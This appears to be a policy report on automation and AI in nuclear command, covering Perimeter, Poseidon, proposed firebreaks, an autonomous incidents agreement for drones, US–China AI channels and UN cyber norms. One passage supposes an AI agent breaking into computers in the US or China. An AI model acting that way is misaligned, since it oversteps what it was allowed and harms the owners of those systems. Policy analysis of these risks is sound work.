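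A human is a good safeguard only if they have an independent reason to doubt the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If software had already combined the satellite data with other sources and shown him a single high probability of attack, he would have had less to question.

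The risk of a mistaken launch also depends on how much time leaders have to decide. As an invented example, suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every 20 years. If leaders have time to investigate and reject 99 out of 100 such alarms, they will order a mistaken launch about once in 2,000 years. If they are rushed and reject only 9 out of 10, they will order one about once in 200 years. A government would be keeping its pledge of human control in either case, because a human makes the decision.

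### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet-built system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the version they built, leaders switch the system on during a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions on the country's territory and loses contact with the military leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker can launch rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

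If that description is still accurate, Perimeter probably satisfies a pledge that humans will control the decision, because the officers can refuse to launch. But they would be cut off from their commanders and would depend on the system's sensors for nearly everything they knew about the attack. A pledge that also covered actions "critical to informing" a decision might require more, such as a second source of evidence that the officers could check themselves.

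Other accounts describe a system that can launch without anyone in the bunker, and outsiders cannot tell whether Russia has changed the design. Even if the system can launch this way, Russia could argue that a human made the decision, because a leader had switched it on and accepted the launch conditions in advance. The pledges do not specify whether this advance approval counts. A useful definition of human control would exclude it, because the leader would be authorising nuclear war hours or days before knowing the facts.

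Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who can switch on a system that guarantees retaliation takes less risk by waiting to see whether an uncertain warning is real. If Perimeter were abolished and Russia had no other way to survive an attack on its leaders, it could therefore rely more on launch on warning, where mistakes are at least as worrying.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed delivery systems

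Poseidon is a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The United States told the First Committee that Russia had tested it during the committee's 2025 session. A pledge of human control over launch would apply when a submarine releases Poseidon, but the torpedo may then travel on its own for days. At 100 km an hour, for example, it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 km, while a land-based missile would take half an hour.

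Like a ballistic missile, Poseidon has no crew and cannot be recalled after launch. It is unusual because the political situation can change completely during its three-day journey. A government might agree to a ceasefire on the second day and have no way to reach the torpedo underwater.

The danger would be greater if Russia sent Poseidons to wait near an enemy's coast during a crisis. They would need either a reliable way to receive orders or instructions on what to do if they received no signal. An instruction to attack after a long silence would amount to predelegating a nuclear launch to a machine, and a broken antenna could then trigger an attack. Russia has not said that it plans to use Poseidon this way.

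Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that uncrewed nuclear delivery systems in general could make accidents and miscalculation more likely. If a crewed bomber loses contact with its base, its crew can turn back, but a drone can only follow its programmed instructions. They also expect states that fear losing their second-strike capability to accept riskier automation. Poseidon fits this argument, since Russia presented it as an answer to American missile defences. So do the war-game teams that automated their retaliation after learning that an enemy could disable their command network.

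The same authors think some automation could make nuclear operations safer by improving reliability and giving leaders more time. A ban on all automation would lose those benefits, so restrictions should focus on systems that can start or carry out an attack after humans can no longer stop it.

### Firebreaks, audits and a ban on uncrewed delivery

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person would have to enter the output of the first into the second. The association calls this gap a "firebreak". It would stop a software fault from passing directly from a warning screen into the launch process, whatever officials intended.

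The United States already has something similar, since its warning teams report to officers who then contact the president. The proposal would mainly keep those people in place while the Pentagon modernises its old equipment. The association also recommends that the new system keep every existing layer of human oversight and leave out unnecessary software functions. A firebreak would do little good if the person simply repeated the warning system's conclusion, so that person would also need access to the original sensor data and permission to express doubt.

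Kimball suggests that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These would work even if an operator was exhausted or too trusting. But their designers would have to specify in advance which actions were escalatory, which is difficult when conventional and nuclear forces are entangled. It would be much easier to block a narrow category, such as any message to a nuclear launcher that lacks a human's authorisation code.

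Kimball also calls for regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and an end to plans for immediate retaliation. Ending those plans would probably reduce risk the most, because leaders would have more time to question a warning. It would also be the hardest to achieve, because the United States has long refused to give up the option of immediate retaliation and China is acquiring it.

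A ban on uncrewed nuclear delivery would need a careful definition, because ballistic missiles are already uncrewed. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes that nuclear powers require a human crew on any recoverable vehicle that carries nuclear weapons. This would rule out a nuclear-armed drone bomber but might not cover Poseidon, which does not return. A broader ban could apply to any uncrewed vehicle able to patrol or wait with a nuclear warhead on board, but negotiators would have to decide whether Poseidon can do this.

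The narrower ban is more realistic because no state is known to have deployed a nuclear-armed drone aircraft, so governments would not be giving up a weapon they already field. Russia has spent years developing Poseidon and would expect something in return for giving it up, perhaps limits on the missile defences that Poseidon was built to evade. The Arms Control Association has separately proposed that autonomous weapons shut down when they lose radio contact. Russia would probably reject that rule if it applied to Poseidon, because it would make the weapon useless.

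### Whether the pledge costs anything

In peacetime, these pledges probably prevent very little in most nuclear-armed states, including China if Richter and Tom's assessment is correct. Leaders rarely want to hand over a decision as important as nuclear launch, so most are promising not to do something they already had no intention of doing.

Some governments have considered letting machines launch nuclear weapons, and at least one has written something close to that into law. Under North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, if an attack endangers their command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer with advance authority would launch it. North Korea has reason to fear an attack on its leader, and a strict pledge of human control would mean giving up a threat it seems to value. It voted against resolution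 80/23.

A government that is content to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch today may feel differently after an enemy develops a better way to find its missiles or kill its leaders. A public promise made beforehand would then give officials an argument against automation. It would not be a strong barrier, since a frightened government could abandon the promise or, more easily, reinterpret it.

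Several governments were willing to say that humans would decide on nuclear launch, but in 2025 none of them would vote for a text asking them to publish how this works and to extend human control over the whole command system. The voting suggests that governments resist these two measures more than the pledge itself, yet the measures would do most to prevent a mistaken launch. The US–China affirmation would be considerably more useful if the two governments added a shared minimum standard for warnings, such as confirmation by two independent kinds of sensor and a human review of the original data before anyone told a leader that an attack was under way.

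## A proposed incidents agreement for autonomous military systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, have proposed an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should operate near a rival's forces, much like the rules the American and Soviet navies set for crewed ships and aircraft in 1972. The agreement is meant to keep drones from starting a war by accident, which a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch would not do.

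### How machines could escalate faster than people

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that competition will push militaries to remove humans from decisions to fire. The communications link to an operator can add a few seconds of delay, and a commander who wants to think needs minutes. Such delays may lose the battle if the enemy's weapons can fire without human approval.

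When two such forces meet in a crisis, software that has to react in a split second might mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn for the start of an attack. Neither military can test for this properly because it doesn't have the other's software.

Altmann and Sauer compare this with automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive down American share prices within minutes. According to a joint report by two US regulators, prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds.

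Their other example is a biology textbook that two booksellers' pricing programs pushed to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. Michael Eisen, a biologist who noticed the listing, found that one program kept its price just below its competitor's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised both prices with every update.

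In both cases somebody had the power to intervene. No authority can halt two rival navies at once.

### An invented encounter between uncrewed boats

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, each send ten uncrewed boats to a disputed shoal. Each boat carries four missiles. Under defensive rules, A's boats may fire if they detect an incoming missile, and B's may fire if any boat in their group has been hit.

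| Time | What happens | Where a human could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Both navies set their firing rules and send out the boats | Commanders could require approval for each shot or limit the number of shots |
| 0 seconds | One of B's boats swerves around a fishing net and heads towards one of A's | An operator who is watching could order A's boat to back away |
| 2 seconds | A's software classifies sun glint as a missile launch | An operator could reject the alarm, but only if the software waits for an answer |
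| 3 seconds | A's boat fires | An operator could abort the missile if it has that function and a working link |
| 8 seconds | The missile sinks B's boat, and B's other boats fire back | B's officers could forbid return fire, but they have only just learned of the attack |
| 10–60 seconds | Both groups keep firing | Either side could order its boats to stop, but the side that stops first may lose them |
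| 2 minutes | Twelve of the 20 boats have sunk | Officers could withdraw the rest |
| 20 minutes | Each government hears that the other fired first | Leaders could wait, compare records or retaliate |

People have the best opportunities to act before the boats meet and after the shooting ends. In between, they have only seconds, and A's own log shows an incoming missile that never existed.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could adopt a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous craft fire only after being fired at. That would not have helped here, because A's software had wrongly detected a shot. A stricter rule would let a boat fire only after its group had suffered physical damage. This lets the enemy shoot first, but a navy can accept that more easily when the boats have no crew.

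### Where the comparison with markets fails

A's ten boats have 40 missiles between them and can't keep firing once those are gone, whereas a trading program can keep placing orders as long as the market is open. The boats can also attack only what is within range, so the fight can't spread from the shoal to an air base 1,000 km away unless other forces join in.

More importantly, leaders still decide what to do next. Lin-Greenberg's war game suggests that they may respond mildly, since nobody has died. Nuclear use would require several more decisions, and most of the people making them would have more than a few seconds to think.

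In other respects the comparison understates the danger. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Trading programs also interact every day, and small crashes are common enough for regulators to learn from them. Rival drone fleets may have interacted little before a serious crisis.

Altmann and Sauer therefore give good reason to expect accidental skirmishes, but weaker reason to expect an accidental nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war would be greater if militaries gave the same freedom to forces that can strike bases and command posts on land.

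### Following missile submarines

Uncrewed vessels could also threaten a second-strike capability without firing. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, points out that unarmed drones might help locate forces that depend on staying hidden. If A's craft were following each of B's missile submarines, A might be able to sink them all at the start of a war.

A lost submarine is very hard to find again. Suppose, for example, that one moves away at 10 km an hour. After a day it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 240 km, an area of about 181,000 square km. If a stationary drone can detect it from 5 km away, covering that circle would take at least 2,300 drones. After two days it would take more than 9,000. A navy would do better to wait for the submarine outside its port or in a narrow strait, then follow it closely.

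Crewed submarines have trailed missile submarines. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* followed a Soviet one for more than six weeks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later developed *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed surface vessel launched in 2016, to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines. But a surface vessel is easy to see, and the submarine's navy can block it or interfere with its sonar. Small underwater drones are harder to notice, but most are too slow to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine if its crew tries to get away.

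Modern missile submarines are also extremely quiet. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other.

No government has publicly shown that uncrewed craft can keep following a nuclear-armed submarine that is trying to escape, though better batteries and sensors could change that. The threat is more credible for China than for the United States, because China's missile submarines are generally thought to be noisier and have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific. Altmann and Sauer add that the possibility of attacks on missile submarines would increase distrust, even if the attacker had little confidence that an attack would work.

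### What the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a summit in Moscow five years later. It limited behaviour, not weapons:

- Ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though the agreement set no fixed distance.
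- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
- Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships had to announce their manoeuvres with recognised flag, light and sound signals, and to warn others when exercising with submerged submarines.
- Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

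The two navies also exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They attracted little publicity, which made it easier for officers to discuss mistakes.

Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become less common. Part of the decline may be due to better relations in the early 1970s rather than to the agreement. The agreement covered the high seas but couldn't settle disputes over where they began. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

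Its definitions exclude much of what navies now want to use. They cover only "manned" aircraft and warships with crews, and the rules on manoeuvring do not cover submerged submarines. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. This would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*.

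### The version for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's "international autonomous incidents agreement" would extend this approach to uncrewed craft, especially at sea and in the air. It need not be legally binding, but states would have to write the rules down. Horowitz and Scharre suggest several measures, each of which could have changed the invented encounter.

**Predictable behaviour.** States would agree on how autonomous craft should act when they meet. A minimum-distance rule, for example, would have kept B's boat from swerving so close to A's. Other countries can check whether a drone keeps its distance even though they can't see its software.

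**Marking** craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts could show how autonomous they are. B would then have had some reason to think that software had fired the first missile without an order. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define and that even operators have misunderstood their own systems.

States would tell each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas. Their militaries would consult about problems, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

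**Keep-out areas.** States could close some areas to autonomous systems, which would have prevented the encounter. But the most dangerous areas are usually those with disputed ownership, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim. A clause saying that the restriction does not affect territorial claims might help.

Keep-out areas would also suit submarines better than a minimum distance. A navy that complained about a drone following its submarine too closely would have to reveal where the submarine had been, whereas a public boundary reveals only a broad patrol area. Russia might accept a keep-out area, since its missile submarines mostly patrol near home. The United States would gain less because its submarines disperse across the oceans. The measure would limit the new threat that drones pose to second-strike forces, but not the existing threat from crewed submarines,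 which could still enter the area.

Altmann and Sauer considered a stricter agreement among the major powers that would restrict encounters between swarms and prohibit autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They thought states would refuse to give up so much military capability, and preferred a general ban on autonomous weapons. An incidents agreement is easier to accept because states could keep all their weapons.

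States have not adopted the idea, and until recently few people had worked on it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS, which had published the proposal. After a workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. CNAS followed up with *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Horowitz (2026) renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

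### Why a state might hide how its drones behave

An enemy that knows exactly when a drone will fire can stay just short of that point, or provoke it deliberately. If A announced that its boats fire only after taking damage, B could surround them safely or plan to destroy them all in its first attack. Uncertainty also deters, because a captain who doesn't know how a drone will respond may leave it alone.

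Marking also tempts navies to cheat. An "uncrewed" mark may invite attack, because the attacker can expect a milder response. A navy could protect its drones by making them look crewed, but rivals would soon stop trusting the marks. Some commanders might instead want their drones to be recognized as uncrewed, since players in RAND's war game used autonomy settings to show resolve.

States could reduce these problems by disclosing only peacetime rules. A promise to stay 1 km away and not to aim weapons reveals little about how a drone fights. The promise would lapse once a war began, but its purpose is to prevent an accidental war.

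Rules can also fail because countries gain an advantage by breaking them. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Older rules on capturing merchant ships required submarines to surface, where they were vulnerable, and navies stopped complying. An incidents agreement is more likely to last if following it puts militaries at little disadvantage. War on the Rocks reports that, in scenario exercises, measures of this kind appeared less effective once a full-blown crisis was under way.

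### The Political Declaration on military AI

The broadest existing voluntary commitment is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched at The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it agree that militaries should use AI lawfully and within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree to test their systems and to be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

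Forty-seven states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and Horowitz now puts the number at 60. China and Russia are not among them. Testing might have caught the sun-glint error, but the declaration has no rules for encounters between two countries' drones. The version that states endorsed in November 2023 also dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions on nuclear use.

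American support for shared principles has since become less certain. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States and China both declined to join a separate declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, according to Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). The refusal did not withdraw the United States from its own declaration, but it makes a serious American effort to recruit China seem unlikely.

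### The US–China incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same measures but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

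The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may deal mainly with hacking rather than drones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. The channel could therefore help most when one government has found an intrusion and doesn't know whether the other government ordered it.

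In November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders' later understanding about human involvement would not have prevented the clash at the shoal, because Bessent said the understanding covered "major" military operations, and a boat defending itself hardly qualifies as one.

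A separate military memorandum on crisis communication would be more relevant to drones. China announced after the September summit that both militaries had agreed to conclude it as soon as possible. Kommersant's *США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in mid-November that progress was slow because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover.

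The US and Chinese militaries already have a suitable forum for discussing drone encounters. They signed agreements on maritime safety in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, and in November 2026 they held their annual review in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Horowitz suggests building an autonomous incidents agreement on this dialogue. In China, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the military, also recommended measures on military AI in 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. But Horowitz and Scharre note that dangerous encounters continued after the 1998 and 2014 agreements, so new rules for drones might have limited effect too.

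### Why hotlines go unanswered

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call between the two defence ministers.

Countries sometimes refuse to communicate as a protest. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore them in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made limited use of the channel afterwards. Joe Biden said at the time of the agreement that he and Xi Jinping would also take each other's calls directly, according to NDTV's *Biden Calls Xi "Dictator" After Meeting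 To Strike Deals On Fentanyl, AI*.

China may also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage more American patrols near its coast by making them safer. An officer who answers the hotline may have no authority to explain an incident before the leadership has decided what to say. Automated weapons would make this worse, because the officer might not yet know why a drone had fired.

United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026), also citing the *South China Morning Post*, says the new memorandum's value will depend on whether it names officials with authority to talk and keeps the channel open during political disputes. The two militaries could also agree to acknowledge every call within 15 minutes, even if only to say they were investigating. In the encounter at the shoal, this acknowledgment would give each government some reason to wait for the other's records before retaliating.

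## The United Nations' voluntary cyber norms

A crisis channel can help two governments after one finds an intruder in its networks. The United Nations has also tried to discourage intrusions. In 2015 experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven norms for states' use of information and communications technology, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Every nuclear-armed state except India and North Korea had an expert in the group. The norms are voluntary, and most concern civilian services or crime.

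### What the norms ask of states

These norms are the most relevant to nuclear risk:

- A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public".
- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts that involve information and communications technology.
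- After an incident, states should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of working out who was responsible, and the nature and extent of the consequences.

Under the other eight norms, states should cooperate to keep cyberspace stable, help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, assist states whose infrastructure is under attack, secure supply chains, report software flaws responsibly, and avoid harming other countries' computer emergency teams.

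The norm on incidents addresses the mistake Washington made in 1998, when it suspected Iraq of intrusions that teenagers had carried out. Following the norm takes time. The European Union's 27 members pool what their national agencies know before deciding whether to blame another state, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Tonga suffered a ransomware attack on its health records in June 2025, and it named the culprit with Australia and New Zealand the following year. That is quick enough for sanctions, but a government that finds malware in its command network during a war scare may have only hours. It could still use that time to ask who else might have put the malware there.

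### Whether nuclear networks count as critical infrastructure

The norms do not define critical infrastructure, and each state decides what counts as its own. South Africa's law, as its delegate described it in July 2026, covers infrastructure vital for national security as well as for public services, a definition that could include a military network. China's delegate listed only civilian examples, such as energy, transport, water and finance. The American list of 16 sectors includes civilian nuclear plants and arms manufacturers but not the armed forces' command networks.

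The norm's wording is also ambiguous. The phrase about services to the public seems to apply only to the second half, so deliberate damage to a military network might still violate the first half. A nuclear-armed state could resolve the ambiguity for its own systems by publicly declaring them critical infrastructure, though other states would not have to agree.

Even on the broadest reading, the norm covers damage and disruption but not access. A hacker who copies files from an early-warning network, or leaves code there for later use, has not yet damaged anything. Yet these are the intrusions a target is most likely to misread as preparation for an attack. In 2025 the United States raised the problem of malware that adversaries place in infrastructure in advance. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) reports that states could not agree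 to mention it.

The norm gives nuclear forces some indirect protection. American military bases buy most of their electricity from the civilian grid, and military messages travel partly over commercial networks. Hackers who attack a power company could therefore affect a command post, or appear to be aiming at one. If states left each other's grids and telephone networks alone, there would be fewer such incidents to misinterpret.

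### Peacetime norms in a crisis or a war

The experts wrote the norms with peacetime in mind. The norms still apply in a crisis before any fighting, when humanitarian law mostly does not. The infrastructure norm forbids a state only from activity "contrary to its obligations under international law." This limit matters once a war begins, because nuclear forces are then generally lawful targets. Disabling an enemy's nuclear command network could therefore be lawful, in which case the norm would not forbid it.

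States have not agreed to say that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations. Many wanted the 2025 report to confirm this, but Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and others called the subject contentious, and the report omits it. Negotiators also deleted a sentence stating that a cyber operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. European states, Britain and Australia had supported it, while Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted it removed.

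The second deletion matters more for nuclear risk because a government considering a cyber operation in a crisis needs to predict whether the target will treat it as spying, sabotage or the start of a war. A shared test would prevent some misunderstandings, though such predictions would still be unreliable.

### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The UN has discussed the security of computer networks since 1998. Six small expert groups worked on it from 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Two working groups open to all members followed. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus, and the working groups reaffirmed them. Cuba's objection is therefore weak when it still argues that the norms lack universal acceptance because most states had no seat in the expert groups.

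The second working group held 11 sessions starting in 2021, according to IISD, and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes its main result as the UN's first "permanent mechanism" on the subject. This Global Mechanism holds a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years, and has two thematic groups. Like the CCW, it decides by consensus.

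The first substantive session took place in New York on 20–24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the delegates' main concerns as ransomware, critical infrastructure, AI and quantum computing, hackers who act for states, commercial hacking tools and disinformation. The list does not include nuclear command networks.

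Delegates spent much of their discussion of military operations accusing other states. Russia's delegate said that NATO members practise attacks on Russian infrastructure in regular exercises, and he criticised satellite internet systems that serve military purposes. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, China's delegate said that an unnamed state, clearly the United States, was building AI into its offensive cyber operations and openly threatening other countries' critical infrastructure. He warned that this could cause strategic miscalculation. Ukraine said Russia uses hacking to amplify the effects of its missile and drone attacks. The Red Cross warned that AI would increase the speed and scale of cyber operations and could lead to "uncontrolled escalation".

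Since July the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, has circulated a proposal for the thematic groups, started a pool of experts and sent out guiding questions. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), the groups will hold their first meetings on 7–11 December. One group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss threats to critical infrastructure, and the other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the skills and institutions that states need to protect it.

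Nigeria, Switzerland and others want the thematic groups to work through scenarios. A useful one would be malware in the computers of a power company that supplies an early-warning radar. Without revealing anything about a real nuclear network, delegates could discuss whom the affected state should call and what it should ask. But they may have less outside help than they need. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the Mechanism's formal sessions, including Hakmeh and Kaspar's own. Russia objected to 43 of them. The thematic groups can still invite experts.

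### The points-of-contact directory

The UN opened a directory of contacts in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for other governments to contact about a cyber incident. The directory is one of the few subjects on which Russia and the West want similar things. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia wants to improve it. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the EU wants states to put existing measures of this kind into practice early.

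The directory would probably help most when criminals or others outside government are behind an attack. Suppose one nuclear power traces an attack to servers in another's territory. If the second state's technical contact quickly shuts the servers down when asked, the first has some reason to think that the second government was not responsible. The norms already include responding to such requests.

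The directory would be less useful for dealing with an intrusion into a nuclear network. The people listed usually work in foreign ministries or civilian computer emergency teams, and would not know about a secret military operation. Asking about the malware would also tell its owner that the target had found it. Russia complained in July that the governments accusing it of cyberattacks had never used the directory, and concluded that they had no evidence or that the attacks had never happened. A simpler explanation is that those governments did not expect an honest answer and did not want to reveal how they had detected the attacks.

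A standard form for messages might speed up communication. The UN secretariat drafted one in 2025, and Thailand suggested adding fields for urgency and confidentiality, which a government would want in a crisis. The EU showed little enthusiasm for the form, the Netherlands wanted it removed, and the final report did not include it.

### Binding law or voluntary norms

Global Partners Digital (2025) calls international law arguably the most divisive issue in the working group. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria have proposed a treaty, a UN convention on information security. Cuba made the fullest case for binding law in July, arguing that voluntary norms depend on political will, that attacks increase every year despite them, and that states use false accusations to justify hostile acts. It wants a treaty with permanent monitoring. Iran wants additional voluntary norms, and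 pointed to American and Israeli cyber operations that accompanied air strikes on its territory.

The United States, most Western governments and many small states want to apply the existing norms. The American delegate said a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others, according to the UN transcript of the threats debate. Israel called a treaty premature because states do not agree on the key concepts. Ukraine noted that the UN Charter is binding and Russia violates it anyway. Pacific island states objected that they have few experts and would rather use them to protect their networks than to negotiate. Western governments also suspect that Russia wants a treaty that would legitimise state control over what people read and write online.

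Ukraine's argument shows that legal status does not guarantee compliance, but legal status could still make a difference. The American argument is weaker, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each had thousands of warheads pointed at the other. Those treaties had a reasonable way to count the weapons, which a cyber treaty would lack.

Russia asks for new binding law but opposed wording that would have clarified how existing binding law applies, including the test for a use of force. Digital Watch also reports that Russia and Iran did not want to tie the use of hacking tools to the voluntary framework, because that might make it seem binding. A government that mainly wanted legal limits on cyber operations would probably have welcomed at least one of these steps.

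The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so it is very unlikely to produce a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly instead, which in December 2024 adopted a convention on cybercrime that Russia had first proposed. But that convention covers crime, and a treaty limiting states' own cyber operations would do little to reduce nuclear risk without the United States. The consensus rule also slows voluntary work. Russia and Iran prevented the working group from adopting a checklist of practical steps for following the norms, so the Mechanism is still discussing it.

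Brazil said in July that states could apply the existing norms and develop new ones at the same time. Kiribati preferred to apply the existing norms first and consider what was missing at the review conference. For nuclear risk, whether a rule would cover hidden access to military networks matters more than whether it is a treaty or a voluntary norm. The 2015 norms do not cover such access, and none of the additions that China and Iran proposed in July clearly would.

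### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers took control of computers at Ukrainian power companies, opened circuit breakers and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with both. Russia denies responsibility, but if the charges are right, a state that helped write the infrastructure norm broke it almost immediately. The charges came nearly five years after the first attack, which suggests how slowly evidence can become public.

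Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the US government sees as preparation for a future conflict, is a harder case. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said that hackers working for China had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. China denies the accusation. The hackers are not known to have shut anything down, so China could argue that even if the accusation were true, it had not violated the infrastructure norm as written.

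The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the campaign at a private meeting, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, the intrusions also serve as a threat, which Beijing would give up by ending them. According to a 2019 New York Times report, which Donald Trump denied, the United States had done much the same by placing malware in Russia's electricity grid.

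Iran said at the July session that it had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the war with the United States and Israel in February 2026, on targets including banks, fuel distribution and telephone networks. The American delegate did not dispute the figure. He said in his speech that states should not target critical infrastructure, and later in the same speech that he was glad Iran had noticed that "the cyber domain is changing".

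### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

At the July session, many governments warned that AI was making attacks faster and easier, and reports over the following months supported their warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring, though AI's share of the increase is uncertain. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek.

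The British agency said the methods were not new and that ordinary security precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Nuclear command networks should be much better protected than the average company. The larger danger is probably confusion about who is responsible for an attack. Cheap tools let more people attempt intrusions that once required a government's resources, so a skilled attack is weaker evidence of who is behind it. In a crisis, this makes the norm on considering all the evidence more important and harder to follow.

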